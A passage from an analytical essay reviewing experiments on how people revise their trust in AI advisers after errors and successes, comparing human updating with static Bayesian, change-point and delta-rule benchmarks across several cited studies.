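Suppose two participants both start at 80% with a true prior strength of 4, and both follow Bayes' rule exactly. For each of them, the belief after a success is 20 points higher than the belief after an error. But they answer the "what if" questions carelessly, one giving a gap of 50 points and the other a gap of 10. The researcher therefore expects a 50-point difference from one and a 10-point difference from the other, and both show 20. The best-fitting slope for the first trial is

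(50 × 20 + 10 × 20) / (50² + 10²) = 0.46

Two perfect updaters appear to underreact by half. The participant with the 50-point gap influences the slope most because regression gives more weight to cases with larger benchmark steps. The distortion shrinks over later trials as real answers begin to outnumber imagined ones, but over ten trials the slope would still be only about 0.6. With smaller mistakes, such as gaps of 30 and 10 points, it would be about 0.9.

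According to the reanalysis by Biswas and colleagues, only 216 of the 656 blocks in the hybrid results use a fixed prior strength. The other 440 keep the prior strength estimated from the participants' answers, and those estimates are the most likely to cause the problem. Changing the fixed value from 5 to 20 hardly affects the slope, but this doesn't test the estimated values.

These estimates appear noisy. Histograms in the paper by Biswas and colleagues show individual slopes of around 10 under the strict rule and above 20 under the lenient one. Slopes this large probably arose because these participants' "what if" answers were so close together that the benchmark steps came out far too small, not because anyone reacted to evidence 20 times as strongly as they should have.

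Regression also gives the most weight to trials where the evidence should have changed people's beliefs the most. Phillips and Edwards found the most conservatism when the poker chips were highly informative, so the regression slope may understate how strongly people usually respond to a typical answer.

### Reports that didn't move

In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that 67.3% of belief reports were identical to the previous report. The static observer changes its belief after every answer, though sometimes only slightly. When the researchers kept only the reports that changed, the slope rose from 0.49 to 0.95.

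So "half the Bayesian rate" describes few individual responses. People usually didn't change their answer, and when they did, the size of the change roughly matched the benchmark. *Belief adjustment* (Henckel, Menzies and colleagues, 2021) had already presented a model for experiments of this kind that treats whether people revise and how far they revise as separate steps.

The 0.95 doesn't show that people update correctly once they decide to update. Suppose a user starts at 80%, lowers her private estimate by 4 points after each of three errors, and reports to the nearest ten. Her private estimates are 76, 72 and 68, but her reports are 80, 70 and 70. The only report that changes falls by 10 points, two and a half times the change in her private estimate. Analyzing only the reports that change therefore exaggerates how strongly people respond. Biswas and colleagues make the same point,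 and treat the 0.95 as a description of people's reports rather than their private beliefs.

Rounding can't explain every unchanged report, however. A model in which belief never changes described the reports best in 233 of 656 blocks, and it did so in all three tasks for 42 participants. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten should still have changed her estimate after seeing the AI get seven of ten grammar questions wrong, unless she started close to 30% or held her view very firmly.

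Comparing first and last beliefs avoids both the regression and the "what if" answers. After ten answers, a static observer with prior strength n0 has closed 10/(n0 + 10) of the distance between its starting belief and the share of answers that were right. That is 71% for a prior strength of 4 and 50% for a prior strength of 10. In the reanalysis, participants who changed at least one report during the experiment began a task 30.5 points from the AI's true accuracy on average and ended it 21.1 points away. They closed 31% of the distance, about as much as an observer with a prior strength of 22. Participants who never changed a report began and ended 29.5 points away.

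This is rough, because random scatter in the reports would make the final distance look larger than it was. It still supports the verdict of underreaction for anyone who started with only a vague idea of how good the AI would be, but not for someone whose opinion already carried as much weight as 20 or more answers, perhaps from long use of similar systems. The verdict therefore still depends on the "what if" answers, because only they can separate these cases.

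### Which belief the step starts from

Biswas and colleagues calculate each benchmark step from the belief the observer would hold at that point, which may be far from the participant's last reported belief. For example, if the user who starts at 80% with a prior strength of 4 sees the AI make three errors in a row, the observer's belief falls to 46%. If she moves half as far as the observer each time, hers falls to 63%.

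The AI then makes a fourth error, and she lowers her estimate by 7 points. The observer, starting from 46%, lowers its estimate by 5.7 points, so she seems to have overreacted. But an observer who started from her 63%, with the same amount of evidence behind it, would have lowered it by 7.9 points, so by that comparison she underreacted. Starting from the observer's belief tests her whole history, including earlier mistakes she may now be correcting, while starting from her own last report tests only the latest revision.

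The choice of starting belief makes little difference to the pooled slope, which depends mainly on the gap between the step after a success and the step after an error. That gap is 12.5 points from either starting belief. The choice matters much more for judging errors on their own.

### Errors and successes in one slope

The 0.52 figure combines reactions to errors with reactions to successes, and the paper's appendix doesn't separate them. People could be overreacting to errors but responding weakly to successes, and the combined figure wouldn't show it.

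Some algebra limits how much could be hidden. Suppose a person always moves *e* times as far as the benchmark after an error and *s* times as far after a success. If the observer's belief stays near *m*, the slope is approximately

m × e + (1 − m) × s

Errors get a weight of *m* because they account for a fraction *m* of the gap between the two benchmark steps. The AI's average accuracy over the three tasks was 60%. At *m* = 0.6, a slope of 0.52 would be compatible with a full response to errors (e = 1) only if *s* were −0.2. People would then have lowered their belief slightly after successes, which is implausible as an average. So unless noise in the priors has pushed the slope well below its true value, participants as a group didn't overreact to errors.

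In the grammar task, people could have responded fully to errors but too little to successes. If the observer's belief there was about 40%, a slope of one half would fit a full response to errors and about one sixth of the benchmark response to successes. According to the paper, separate regressions for each task confirmed the general pattern, but this wouldn't rule out such a split.

In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models to each block. Among the 13 that predict a whole sequence of beliefs, one with different learning rates for good and bad news fitted best in 171 of 656 blocks. This count doesn't show which kind of news had the larger effect. It is also a weak guide to how many participants reacted unevenly, because when they simulated people who followed this model, their fitting procedure identified the model only 40% of the time.

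The experiment also provides little evidence about rare mistakes by a good AI, which most discussions of lost trust are about. Of the twelve errors each participant saw, seven were in the grammar task, four in travel planning and only one in the 90% accurate image task.

### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues also asked whether people start afresh when the same AI moves on to a new task. They found that each extra point of belief at the end of one task was associated with 0.30 extra points at the start of the next. Their benchmark assumes that a rational person would reset fully, which would make this figure zero, so they call the carry-over belief inertia and a departure from Bayesian rationality.

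A full reset is right only for an observer who thinks an AI's reliability at one task is unrelated to its reliability at another. Most people would expect a single system to have some general ability. Suppose an observer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be generally strong or generally weak. A strong assistant has a three-in-four chance of being good at any given task (90% reliable) and is otherwise bad at it (30% reliable). A weak one has a one-in-four chance of being good. The observer therefore starts by expecting 60% reliability on a new task.

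If the assistant proves good at the first task, the odds that it is strong rise to 3 to 1. The probability that it is good at the next task is then 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4, or 5/8, and the belief about that task is 67.5%. If the assistant proves bad at the first task, the same calculation gives 52.5%. A 60-point difference in the belief about one task therefore produces a 15-point difference in the belief about the next, so the correct carry-over is 0.25 per point, close to the 0.30 in the experiment. In this example, the correct carry-over equals the correlation the observer expects between the AI's reliability at one task and at another. A full reset corresponds to a correlation of zero.

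The experimenters knew that the earlier task was uninformative because they had written the script, but participants didn't. An observer who knew the three accuracies, but not which task had which, should even have moved the other way, because the next task's accuracy averaged 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Participants seem to have had little idea which tasks would suit the AI, so they had little to go on beyond a general impression of the assistant. With the previous task's final belief held constant, their opening beliefs were no higher for the image and travel tasks than for grammar.

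How much carry-over took place is less clear, because some people are more optimistic about machines than others. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation gave opening beliefs 8.4 points higher. An optimist will tend to end one task with a high belief and start the next with a high belief, even if she learns nothing in between. The simplest regression gives a carry-over of 0.43, and the 0.30 comes from a model that partly allows for stable differences between people. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant only with herself, the figure dropped to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

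That last figure is probably too low because each person contributes only two transitions between tasks. Someone who happens to report a high starting belief in the second task will tend to finish that task with a high belief too, and their starting belief in the third task will then look low by comparison. This creates a spurious negative relationship that can cancel a real positive one.

The random task order provides better evidence because people who came from an accurate task were no more optimistic by nature than people who came from an inaccurate one. Each extra point of accuracy in the previous task raised the next opening belief by 0.088 points, so coming from the 90% task instead of the 30% task raised it by about 5 points. If final beliefs reflected roughly 30% of the difference in accuracy, as the share of the distance people closed within tasks suggests, the 60-point difference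 moved final beliefs by about 18 points. The 5-point effect on the next opening belief then implies a carry-over of about 0.3.

Some carry-over probably occurred, at a rate consistent with an observer who expects a modest correlation between tasks. To show that it was too large, a researcher would need to measure beforehand how strongly participants expected skill at one task to go with skill at another, and Biswas and colleagues didn't do this.

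## When the AI's reliability may have changed

Suppose a user has checked 1,000 answers from an AI service and found 980 of them right. The service then gets ten answers wrong in a row. The static observer, which assumes constant reliability, now counts 980 right answers in 1,010 and lowers its estimate of the service's reliability from 98% to 97%. A sensible user would have stopped relying on the service several answers earlier. A service that is right 98% of the time would almost never make ten errors in a row, but a broken one easily could. The static observer's assumption rules out the possibility that the service has broken.

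An AI's reliability can change when a provider replaces the model behind a service, or when a user starts using the service for a kind of work it does badly. Strickland and colleagues list changes of context, noisy sensors and cyberattacks as causes, and note that weather affects the systems that help air traffic controllers resolve conflicts. They add that an operator who learned like the static observer would adapt very slowly after an attack on a system with a long record of good performance, which would make the attack more damaging.

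### An observer that allows for jumps

A change-point observer allows that the AI's reliability may have jumped to a new level. It needs two assumptions that the static observer doesn't. One is the hazard rate, which is the probability at each outcome that reliability has just changed. The other is what the new level is likely to be.

Take a user whose starting belief had a mean of 80% and a prior strength of 5. She has since seen 40 answers, 36 of them right, so her tally, including the prior, is 40 right and 5 wrong, and her belief is 88.9%. When the AI then makes an error, the static observer's belief falls to 40/46, or 87.0%, a benchmark step of 1.9 points.

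Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI's reliability changed just before this answer, to a level drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The calculation has four steps.

1. Before the answer arrives, the observer's belief is 0.95 × 88.9 + 0.05 × 50, or 86.9%.
2. An error has a probability of 0.11 if nothing has changed and 0.50 if reliability has jumped, so the likelihood ratio in favor of a jump is 4.5. The odds of a jump rise from 1 to 19 to 4.5 to 19, which is a probability of 19%.
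3. If nothing has changed, belief should now be 87.0%, as before. If reliability has jumped, the old record is irrelevant. A uniform belief is worth one imagined right answer and one wrong one, so after an error its mean is 1/3.
4. The new belief is the weighted average, 0.809 × 87.0 + 0.191 × 33.3, or 76.7%.

With a hazard rate of 5%, the error lowers the observer's belief by about 10 points, more than five times the static observer's drop. With a hazard rate of 1%, the drop is about 4 points. So a user with this record who lowers her belief by 10 points overreacts badly by the static observer's standard, but hardly at all by the standard of an observer with a 5% hazard rate.

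The table also shows what should happen after the next answer. All the figures are percentage points.

| Observer | Fall after one error | Further fall if the next answer is wrong too | Recovery if the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Hazard rate 1%, uniform new level | 3.9 | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| Hazard rate 5%, uniform new level | 10.3 | 24.5 | 7.4 |
| Hazard rate 5%, new level drawn from her starting belief | 3.2 | 5.5 | 1.0 |

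Each further error lowers the static observer's estimate of the AI's reliability slightly less than the last. A second error in a row can lower a change-point observer's estimate more than twice as much as the first, because two errors together are much stronger evidence that the AI's reliability has changed. If a correct answer follows the first error instead, the estimate regains most of the loss, assuming a 5% hazard rate and a uniformly distributed new reliability level. A user whose estimate drops ten points after an error and rises seven after the next correct answer may therefore look erratic while updating correctly.

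The last row of the table shows that the benchmark depends on how the new reliability level is drawn, as well as on the hazard rate. A uniform draw implies that half of all jumps leave the AI wrong more often than right. That assumption might be reasonable for a cyberattack, but a routine update usually leaves the AI about as reliable as the user first expected. If the new level is drawn from her starting belief, which has a mean of 80%, a 5% hazard rate makes the step 3.2 points instead of 10.3.

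For simplicity, these figures assume that reliability could have jumped only once, just before the first error. A full change-point observer allows for a jump before every answer. It keeps a separate tally for each possible time of the last jump and weights the tallies by how well they explain the record. A hazard rate of 5% implies about two jumps during the first 40 answers, so this observer would give the older answers less weight, which tends to make its estimate move more after each new answer. The order of the errors would also matter, with four at the start of the record affecting the estimate less than four at the end.

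### Learning rates

The delta rule, one of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compared, is a simpler equation:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error, and α is the learning rate, the share of the gap that the learner closes each time. The static observer follows the same equation with a learning rate of 1/(n0 + t), which shrinks as the number of outcomes, *t*, grows. The delta rule keeps the rate constant, so old outcomes gradually lose influence. The latest outcome has a weight of α, the one before it α × (1 − α), and so on.

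A single learning rate controls both how far the estimate moves after each outcome and how quickly it catches up after a lasting change, so no single rate can produce both large swings and slow catching up. With a rate of 0.03, an error lowers an estimate of 90% by 2.7 points, and 40 answers after a change the learner still has 30% of the gap to close. With a rate of 0.35, an error lowers the same estimate by 31.5 points, and the learner closes nearly the whole gap within ten answers.

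The two-speed version, which Strickland and colleagues call the two-kernel delta rule, can produce both. The learner keeps two estimates of the same thing, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. She normally reports the slow one, but if the two differ by more than a threshold, she takes this as a sign of change and reports the fast one.

Suppose the slow and fast estimates both start at 90%, their learning rates are 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold is 31 points. After one error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one is 58.5%. The gap is just under the threshold, so she reports 87%. After a second error, the slow estimate is 85% and the fast one is 38%, so she reports 38%. If the next answer is right, the fast estimate rises to 60%, the gap narrows to 25 points, and she reports 85% again.

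The two-speed rule resembles the change-point observer, for whom a second error in a row also matters much more than the first. If the observer assumes a 5% hazard rate and a new reliability level drawn from a uniform distribution, its steps are equivalent to learning rates of 0.12 after the first error and 0.32 after the second. The two-speed rule changes its learning rate more abruptly and needs no probabilities.

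### The ship experiments

Strickland and colleagues analysed data from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues at the University of Western Australia. Students sorted ships into six types using a set of rules. For each ship, they made their own choice, rated their confidence in it, saw the automated adviser's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and, on the same screen, stated how reliable they believed the adviser was.

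| Experiment | Ships | The adviser's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 ships, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, starting with either |
| 3 | 160 | 90%, except for ships 41 to 80, when it was 70%, 50% or 30% |

That makes eight conditions, and each student took part in only one. Participants had complete feedback but no warning that reliability could change. In the first two experiments, they were told nothing about the adviser's reliability. In the third, they were told in the instructions that its past performance indicated 90% reliability. That figure was accurate at the start but not from ship 41 to ship 80.

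Hutchinson and colleagues found that average judgements moved towards the adviser's true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. Yet the latest outcome had a large effect on each judgement. These findings seem to conflict at first, because someone who reacts strongly to each outcome should catch up quickly.

They are compatible if most of the reaction to each answer is temporary. In the two-speed example, the report fell to 38% after two errors and returned to 85% after one success, while the slow estimate hardly moved. Such a learner's reports swing widely from one ship to the next, but her typical report follows the slow estimate, which takes dozens of ships to catch up with a change in the AI's reliability. The averages could also combine some people who react mainly to the last outcome with others who barely react at all.

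### Which model described whom

Strickland and colleagues fitted each model separately to each of the 240 participants. Besides the static Bayesian model and the two delta rules, they tested three models in which people recall a few past outcomes, a baseline in which belief never changes, and a model named after the saying "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". In this last model, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it passes a threshold, then base it only on outcomes since the suspected change. Of the models tested, this is the closest to a change-point observer. They compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

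When they added up the scores in each condition, the two-speed rule won in seven of the eight. A memory model won in the other, which alternated between 95% and 55% and started low. Without one participant who gave unusual responses, the two-speed rule won there too.

The average slow learning rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 across conditions. The average fast rate ranged from 0.31 to 0.44 in six conditions and was 0.21 and 0.11 in the other two. Strickland and colleagues explain that the ordinary delta rule came second in most conditions because it couldn't match both the effect of the latest outcome and the slow drift across the session.

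The two-speed rule had the best total score, but it wasn't the best model for most participants. For 83% of participants, one model was clearly better than the rest. Among these participants, depending on the condition, the two-speed rule was best for 17% to 48%, the "if it ain't broke" model for 9% to 37%, the baseline without learning for 7% to 47%, and the static Bayesian model for 0% to 9%.

The response slider returned to 50% before every judgement, so participants couldn't repeat their last answer by leaving it alone. In an earlier study of probability learning that favoured the "if it ain't broke" model, the slider stayed where the participant had left it. Later work by Forsgren and colleagues suggests that this discouraged small revisions and made beliefs appear to move in occasional jumps. The same problem may have contributed to the many unchanged reports that Biswas and colleagues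 found. Resetting the slider to 50%, however, may pull reports towards the middle. Strickland and colleagues repeated the analysis with a correction for people who systematically overstate or understate probabilities, and the two-speed rule still performed best.

### What a poor fit proves

When reliability changes suddenly, forgetting old outcomes can make estimates more accurate, so the static observer's poor fit isn't evidence of irrationality. For example, in the condition where reliability dropped from 95% to 55%, a static observer with a prior mean of 80% and a prior strength of 5 would estimate 93% after the first 40 ships. After 40 more, its estimate would be 75%, which is 20 points too high. Over those last 40 ships, a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 would lower the same 93% to 66%, which is only 11 points too high.

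In the condition where reliability stayed at 75%, the static observer would have done well, but it best described only 4% of the clearly classified participants. Participants in this condition had no more reason than anyone else to assume that reliability was constant, since the instructions didn't promise it. A user can only act on a reasonable guess at the hazard rate, and nobody asked participants what rate they assumed.

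The two-speed rule broadly suits a world with sudden changes, but people may still have adjusted their estimates by the wrong amount. In the constant condition, the average learning rates were 0.01 and 0.44, and the average threshold was 31 points. Suppose someone with these values has a slow estimate of 75% and, after a run of successes, a fast estimate of 95%. Two errors in a row would take her report to 30%. A change-point observer that believes 75% based on a tally of 45, and assumes a 5% hazard rate and a uniform distribution for the new level, would drop only to 62%. An adviser that is right three times in four makes two errors in a row quite often, so the drop to 30% looks like a substantial overreaction to a short run of errors.

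That comparison is only suggestive, because averages of fitted values may not describe any actual participant. People's slow adjustment suggests the opposite bias. A change-point observer would need far fewer than 40 ships to notice a drop from 95% to 55%, so people who still lag at the end of such a phase have underreacted to a lasting change. The same person can overreact to two errors from a steady adviser and underreact to twenty errors from one that has deteriorated.

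The experimenters nearly always fixed in advance how many recommendations would be correct in each block of eight or ten ships, which further complicates the choice of observer. In the third experiment, for example, the adviser made exactly one error in every ten ships during the 90% phases. Someone who knew this would become more confident after an error, since the rest of the block had to be correct. Strickland and colleagues mention this pattern to explain why one of the memory models fitted badly. If the benchmark observer knew the pattern, every drop in participants' belief after an error in those phases would count as a move in the wrong direction, even though nobody had told participants about it.

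### Misjudging how often things change

A cleaner test would tell people the hazard rate and see whether they use it. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, did this with coloured balls instead of AI answers. In each round, a computer drew ten balls, starting from a bin of mostly red balls. Before every draw, it might switch to a bin of mostly blue balls for the rest of the round. After each ball, 40 people at the University of Chicago stated the probability that the switch had happened.

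The screen always showed the chance of a switch (2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw) and the contents of both bins (60:40, 75:25 or 90:10, with the ratio reversed between bins). Participants saw every ball, but learned only at the end of a round whether and when the switch had happened. Massey and Wu could therefore calculate the Bayesian answer without guessing what participants assumed. They calculated each step of this benchmark from the participant's own previous judgement.

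People underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of switch probability and bin contents. After a blue ball, which was evidence of a switch, the median judgement rose by 8.4 points when it should have risen by 15.8. But Massey and Wu were more interested in how the reaction varied. They proposed that people attend mainly to the signal, here the colour of the ball, and neglect the system that produced it, here the chance of a switch and the contents of the bins. This "system neglect" would make people react in much the same way in every combination, so they would be most likely to overreact where change is rare and signals are noisy, and to underreact where change is common and signals are clear.

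The raw changes support this less strongly than the paper suggests. In the most changeable condition with the clearest signals, the median change was 11.6 points against a benchmark of 23.1. In the most stable condition with the noisiest signals, it was 2.2 points against 5.6. The shortfall in points was much larger in the first condition, as predicted. But people made 50% of the benchmark change in the first condition and 39% in the second, which is the reverse of the prediction.

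The better evidence comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to the judgements. In this model, a weight of 1 means that people used the switch probability correctly. The weight fell steadily from 1.69 when the probability was 2% to 0.50 when it was 20%. If the weight acts as a multiplier on the probability, people treated 2% as about 3% and 20% as 10%. The weight on the contents of the bins also fell, from 1.78 for the noisiest bins to 0.78 for the clearest. System neglect appeared again in a second experiment, designed to rule out random error in the responses as the cause, and in a third, in which people predicted the next ball. Practice reduced the neglect after the first few rounds but didn't remove it.

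If people treat AI services the same way, whether they overreact or underreact to an error will depend on the service. If users acted as though every service had a hazard rate of 3%, then with the record of 36 right answers in 40 and a uniform new level, they would lower their belief by 7.3 points after an error. That is nearly twice the right amount for a service with a hazard rate of 1%, and about 30% too little for one with a rate of 5%. The AI's earlier accuracy corresponds to the contents of the bins. Under the same assumptions, an error is 50 times as likely after a jump as before it if the AI had been right 99% of the time, but only 1.7 times as likely if it had been right 70% of the time. System neglect would therefore make people underreact to an error by the more accurate AI and overreact to one by the less accurate AI.

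This is an extrapolation, because nobody tells users of an AI service its hazard rate. They have to guess it, and a user who guesses wrong because they have little experience with the service isn't neglecting the hazard rate.

### Streaks in an AI's record

People may also expect an AI's streak of successes or failures to continue or to reverse. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) studied these expectations in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, a Helsinki discussion paper. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from 810 after removing the fastest and slowest. Everyone saw the same 24 records, each a series of eight successes and failures, and decided after each record whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. One group believed the records came from an AI model predicting stock prices, another from a person doing so, and a third from dice rolls against a fixed but unknown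 threshold.

The instructions said that all the predictions in a record came from the same AI model or person, and that different records could come from different models or people. This suggested that reliability was constant within a record, though a single model can predict some stocks better than others. Participants received no feedback until they had judged all 24 records.

People were much more willing to count on the next outcome after records of mostly successes than after mirror-image records of mostly failures. The share who did so was 56 percentage points higher for AI, 61 points higher for human forecasters and 30 points higher for dice. The difference between AI and humans was too small for a simple test to detect, but a more detailed regression did detect it.

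Herold and colleagues isolated the effect of order by comparing records that had the same outcomes in reverse order, such as four successes at the end rather than at the start. For dice, people were 14 points less likely to count on a success when the successes came late. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely to come next. For AI and human forecasters the effect was close to zero, although in the regression people showed a slight tendency to expect reversals from AI.

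People's choices fit both a static observer, which ignores order, and a change-point observer. Suppose the change-point observer starts with a uniform belief and allows for one jump during the record, with a hazard rate of 5%. After a record of six successes and two failures that ends with four successes in a row, it gives the next success a probability of 71%. After the same record in reverse, it gives 67%. It would count on the next outcome in both cases, so a yes-or-no question can't separate the two observers. Neither observer accounts for the slight expectation of reversals from AI.

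The lack of an order effect also seems to contradict the ship experiments, where the latest outcome had a large effect, but the procedures differ enough to explain this. The students saw the adviser succeed or fail one ship at a time and gave a probability after each, whereas Herold and colleagues showed participants a finished record and asked them to make a choice. Herold and colleagues also deliberately left open whether participants' inferences were correct, so their results show how beliefs differ between sources but not which beliefs are biased.

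### An AI that got worse and then recovered

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied how trust changes when an AI becomes less accurate and then recovers. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people classified 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes into two types, and others decided whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

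Participants read that the AI had proved very good at the task in a test but might make some errors, and half also read a warning to stay cautious. The instructions did not mention that the AI might get worse or better. Participants received feedback on correct answers only in the practice rounds, so during the main task they had to judge the advice by their own view of the images. They could do this to some extent, since they accepted 86% of correct recommendations and 45% of wrong ones.

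Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale at five moments. Peters and Scharlau report that trust had hardly changed after the block with 75% accuracy, fell by the end of the block with 45% accuracy, and didn't recover afterwards. Participants' performance and their ratings of how much they used the advice both recovered fully. The direction of the change in trust is less certain, though, because the abstract of *Interacting with fallible AI* says that trust rose after the decline, while the results and discussion say that it fell.

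If trust did fall and stay down, whether this was an overreaction depends on which observer is the benchmark. Suppose participants had recognised every error. A static observer with a starting mean of 80% and a prior strength of 5 would believe 89% before the decline, 75% at the end of it and 80% after the last image. It would regain only 5 of the 14 points it had lost, so a lasting loss of trust would be correct. A change-point observer would infer that the AI had changed twice and would discard most of the evidence from the bad period. Its belief would be back near 89% by the end, so people whose trust stayed low would be overreacting to errors from a problem the AI no longer had.

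However, participants didn't recognise every error, and this affects the recovery more than the decline. Someone who disagrees with the AI on many images in a row has good reason to think it has deteriorated. When the disagreements become rarer again, she can't tell whether the AI has improved or the images have become easier to agree on. A cautious observer with the same evidence would also regain trust slowly.

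## When some errors reveal more than others

The static and change-point observers treat an error on a simple sum and an error on a problem most adults can't solve as the same evidence. To tell the two apart, an observer needs separate likelihoods for each kind of error, that is, the probability that a good system would make it and the probability that a bad one would.

Suppose a user thinks there is an 80% chance that her assistant is a good system rather than a bad one (odds of 4 to 1). Good systems fail 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones. Bad systems fail 20% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones.

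If the assistant gets an easy question wrong, the likelihood ratio of good to bad is 0.01/0.20, or 1/20. The odds that it is good drop to 1 to 5, a probability of 17%. If it gets a hard question wrong, the ratio is 0.30/0.60, or 1/2, and the probability drops only to 67%. Her estimate of the chance that it answers the next hard question correctly changes less, because even a bad system gets many answers right. That estimate starts at 64% and falls to 45% after the easy error or 60% after the hard one.

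"Easy" here means easy for people. Suppose a question's difficulty for people doesn't help predict the AI's errors, and half of all questions are easy. With the same overall failure rates as before, a good system fails 15.5% of questions of either kind and a bad one fails 40%. Any error should then lower the probability that the system is good from 80% to 61%. A user who drops to 17% after an error on an easy question has lowered their estimate more than three times as much as they should, and one who drops to 67% after an error on a hard question should have lowered it slightly more.

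An error on an easy question reveals more than an error on a hard one only if it better distinguishes good systems from bad ones. If good systems fail 5% of easy questions and 15% of hard ones, and bad systems fail 20% and 60%, the likelihood ratio is 1/4 for both kinds of error. Both types of system fail hard questions three times as often as easy ones, but an easy error and a hard one are equally strong evidence that a system is bad.

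### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge AI with a model that they learned from judging other people. They call this human projection. In the model, each person or AI has a single level of ability, each task has a single level of difficulty, and failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. (The inequality that they print for failures runs the other way, but their predictions need this version.) Users then fill in the difficulty of a task for the AI from its difficulty for people:

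perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

The degree of projection, λ, runs from 0 for someone who ignores human difficulty to 1 for someone who relies on it entirely.

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of online participants who got it wrong. They then gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 each problem once. It answered 82% correctly, and its errors were spread almost evenly from the easiest problems to the hardest.

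They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen human test-taker. Each participant solved ten problems and stated the chance that ChatGPT, or the human, had got each one right. On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, very close to its true accuracy, but they gave it about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For each extra percentage point of human difficulty, predictions fell by 0.32 points for ChatGPT and by about twice that for humans.

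The next part used samples of 809 and 231 people. Participants gave their prediction for one hard problem, learned whether the same test-taker, ChatGPT or a human, had solved a different problem that was either very easy or very hard, and then predicted the first one again. Failing an easy problem lowered belief in ChatGPT more than failing a hard one did. The regression coefficient is 0.076 points of belief per point of difficulty, or about 5 points over the 68-point gap between the two sets of failed problems. For human test-takers, the difference was about 11 points. Solving a hard problem raised belief in ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving an easy one.

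Dreyfuss and Raux compare these results with a "flat" benchmark, an observer whose beliefs don't depend on how hard a task is for humans. They didn't calculate how far belief should move after a failure. People reacted more to failures on easy tasks than on hard ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether they overreacted to the easy failures, underreacted to the hard ones, or both.

### Sixty chances to learn

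A wrong mental model should matter less once people have plenty of evidence, unless it also distorts how they interpret that evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 60 maths problems, half easy for people and half hard. For each problem, participants chose either a random human or an AI to solve it, then saw whether the one they chose had got it right. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

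Someone who projects fully can't settle on that policy. When she sees the AI beat humans on hard problems, she infers that it has more ability and so must beat them on easy problems too. She will end up using the AI for every problem or for none, even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly to every outcome.

Fifty-nine people worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo, and 58 worked with the same AI described as a black box. At the end, everyone chose who should solve ten more problems of each type. In the Morgan group, 34% gave every problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people chose the best policy in the Morgan group (55%) than in the black-box group (73%). Giving everything to the AI was a fairly small mistake, with 13.2 expected successes out of 20 instead of 14.4 under the best policy.

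Here projection led to too much reliance, because it makes people overrate an AI on easy tasks. It also makes them punish an AI for failing those tasks. But more than half of the Morgan group found the best policy, so full projection can't describe most people. The evidence that the black box helped people find the best policy is also weaker than the evidence that it reduced all-AI choices. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced all-AI choices but didn't make the best policy more common. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the two types of problem "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

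### Equally useless answers

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat brand to buy, Dewey might explain where to install the seat, or it might discuss baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but the first is a mistake that a person might make.

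Dreyfuss and Raux had parents rate real exchanges for usefulness and for the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question in the same way. They used these ratings to build five pairs of failures that were equally useless but differed in how reasonable they seemed. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two failures. One group saw the reasonable versions of the failures, and the other saw the unreasonable versions.

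The unreasonable failures lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust 75% more. Participants who saw the unreasonable failures were also less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles (39% against 49%). Within three weeks, 1.3% of them had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the other group (roughly 6 people against 15).

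According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the unreasonable answers were no more informative than the reasonable ones, since Dewey picks answers by its own measure of similarity and is highly accurate overall. But two answers can be equally useless to the person asking and still differ in what they reveal about the chatbot. Suppose a good chatbot misunderstands 10% of questions, a fifth of them unreasonably, and a bad one misunderstands 30%, half of them unreasonably. An unreasonable failure has a probability of 2% from the good chatbot and 15% from the bad one, while a reasonable failure has a probability of 8% and 15%. If the odds that a chatbot is good start at 4 to 1, an unreasonable failure lowers the probability that it is good to 35%, and a reasonable failure lowers it to 68%. If a fifth of the misunderstandings were unreasonable for both chatbots, either failure would lower it to 57%. Researchers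 would need to compare the mistakes of better and worse chatbots to know which case is closer to the truth, and Dewey's overall accuracy can't replace that comparison.

### How far the verdict depends on one model

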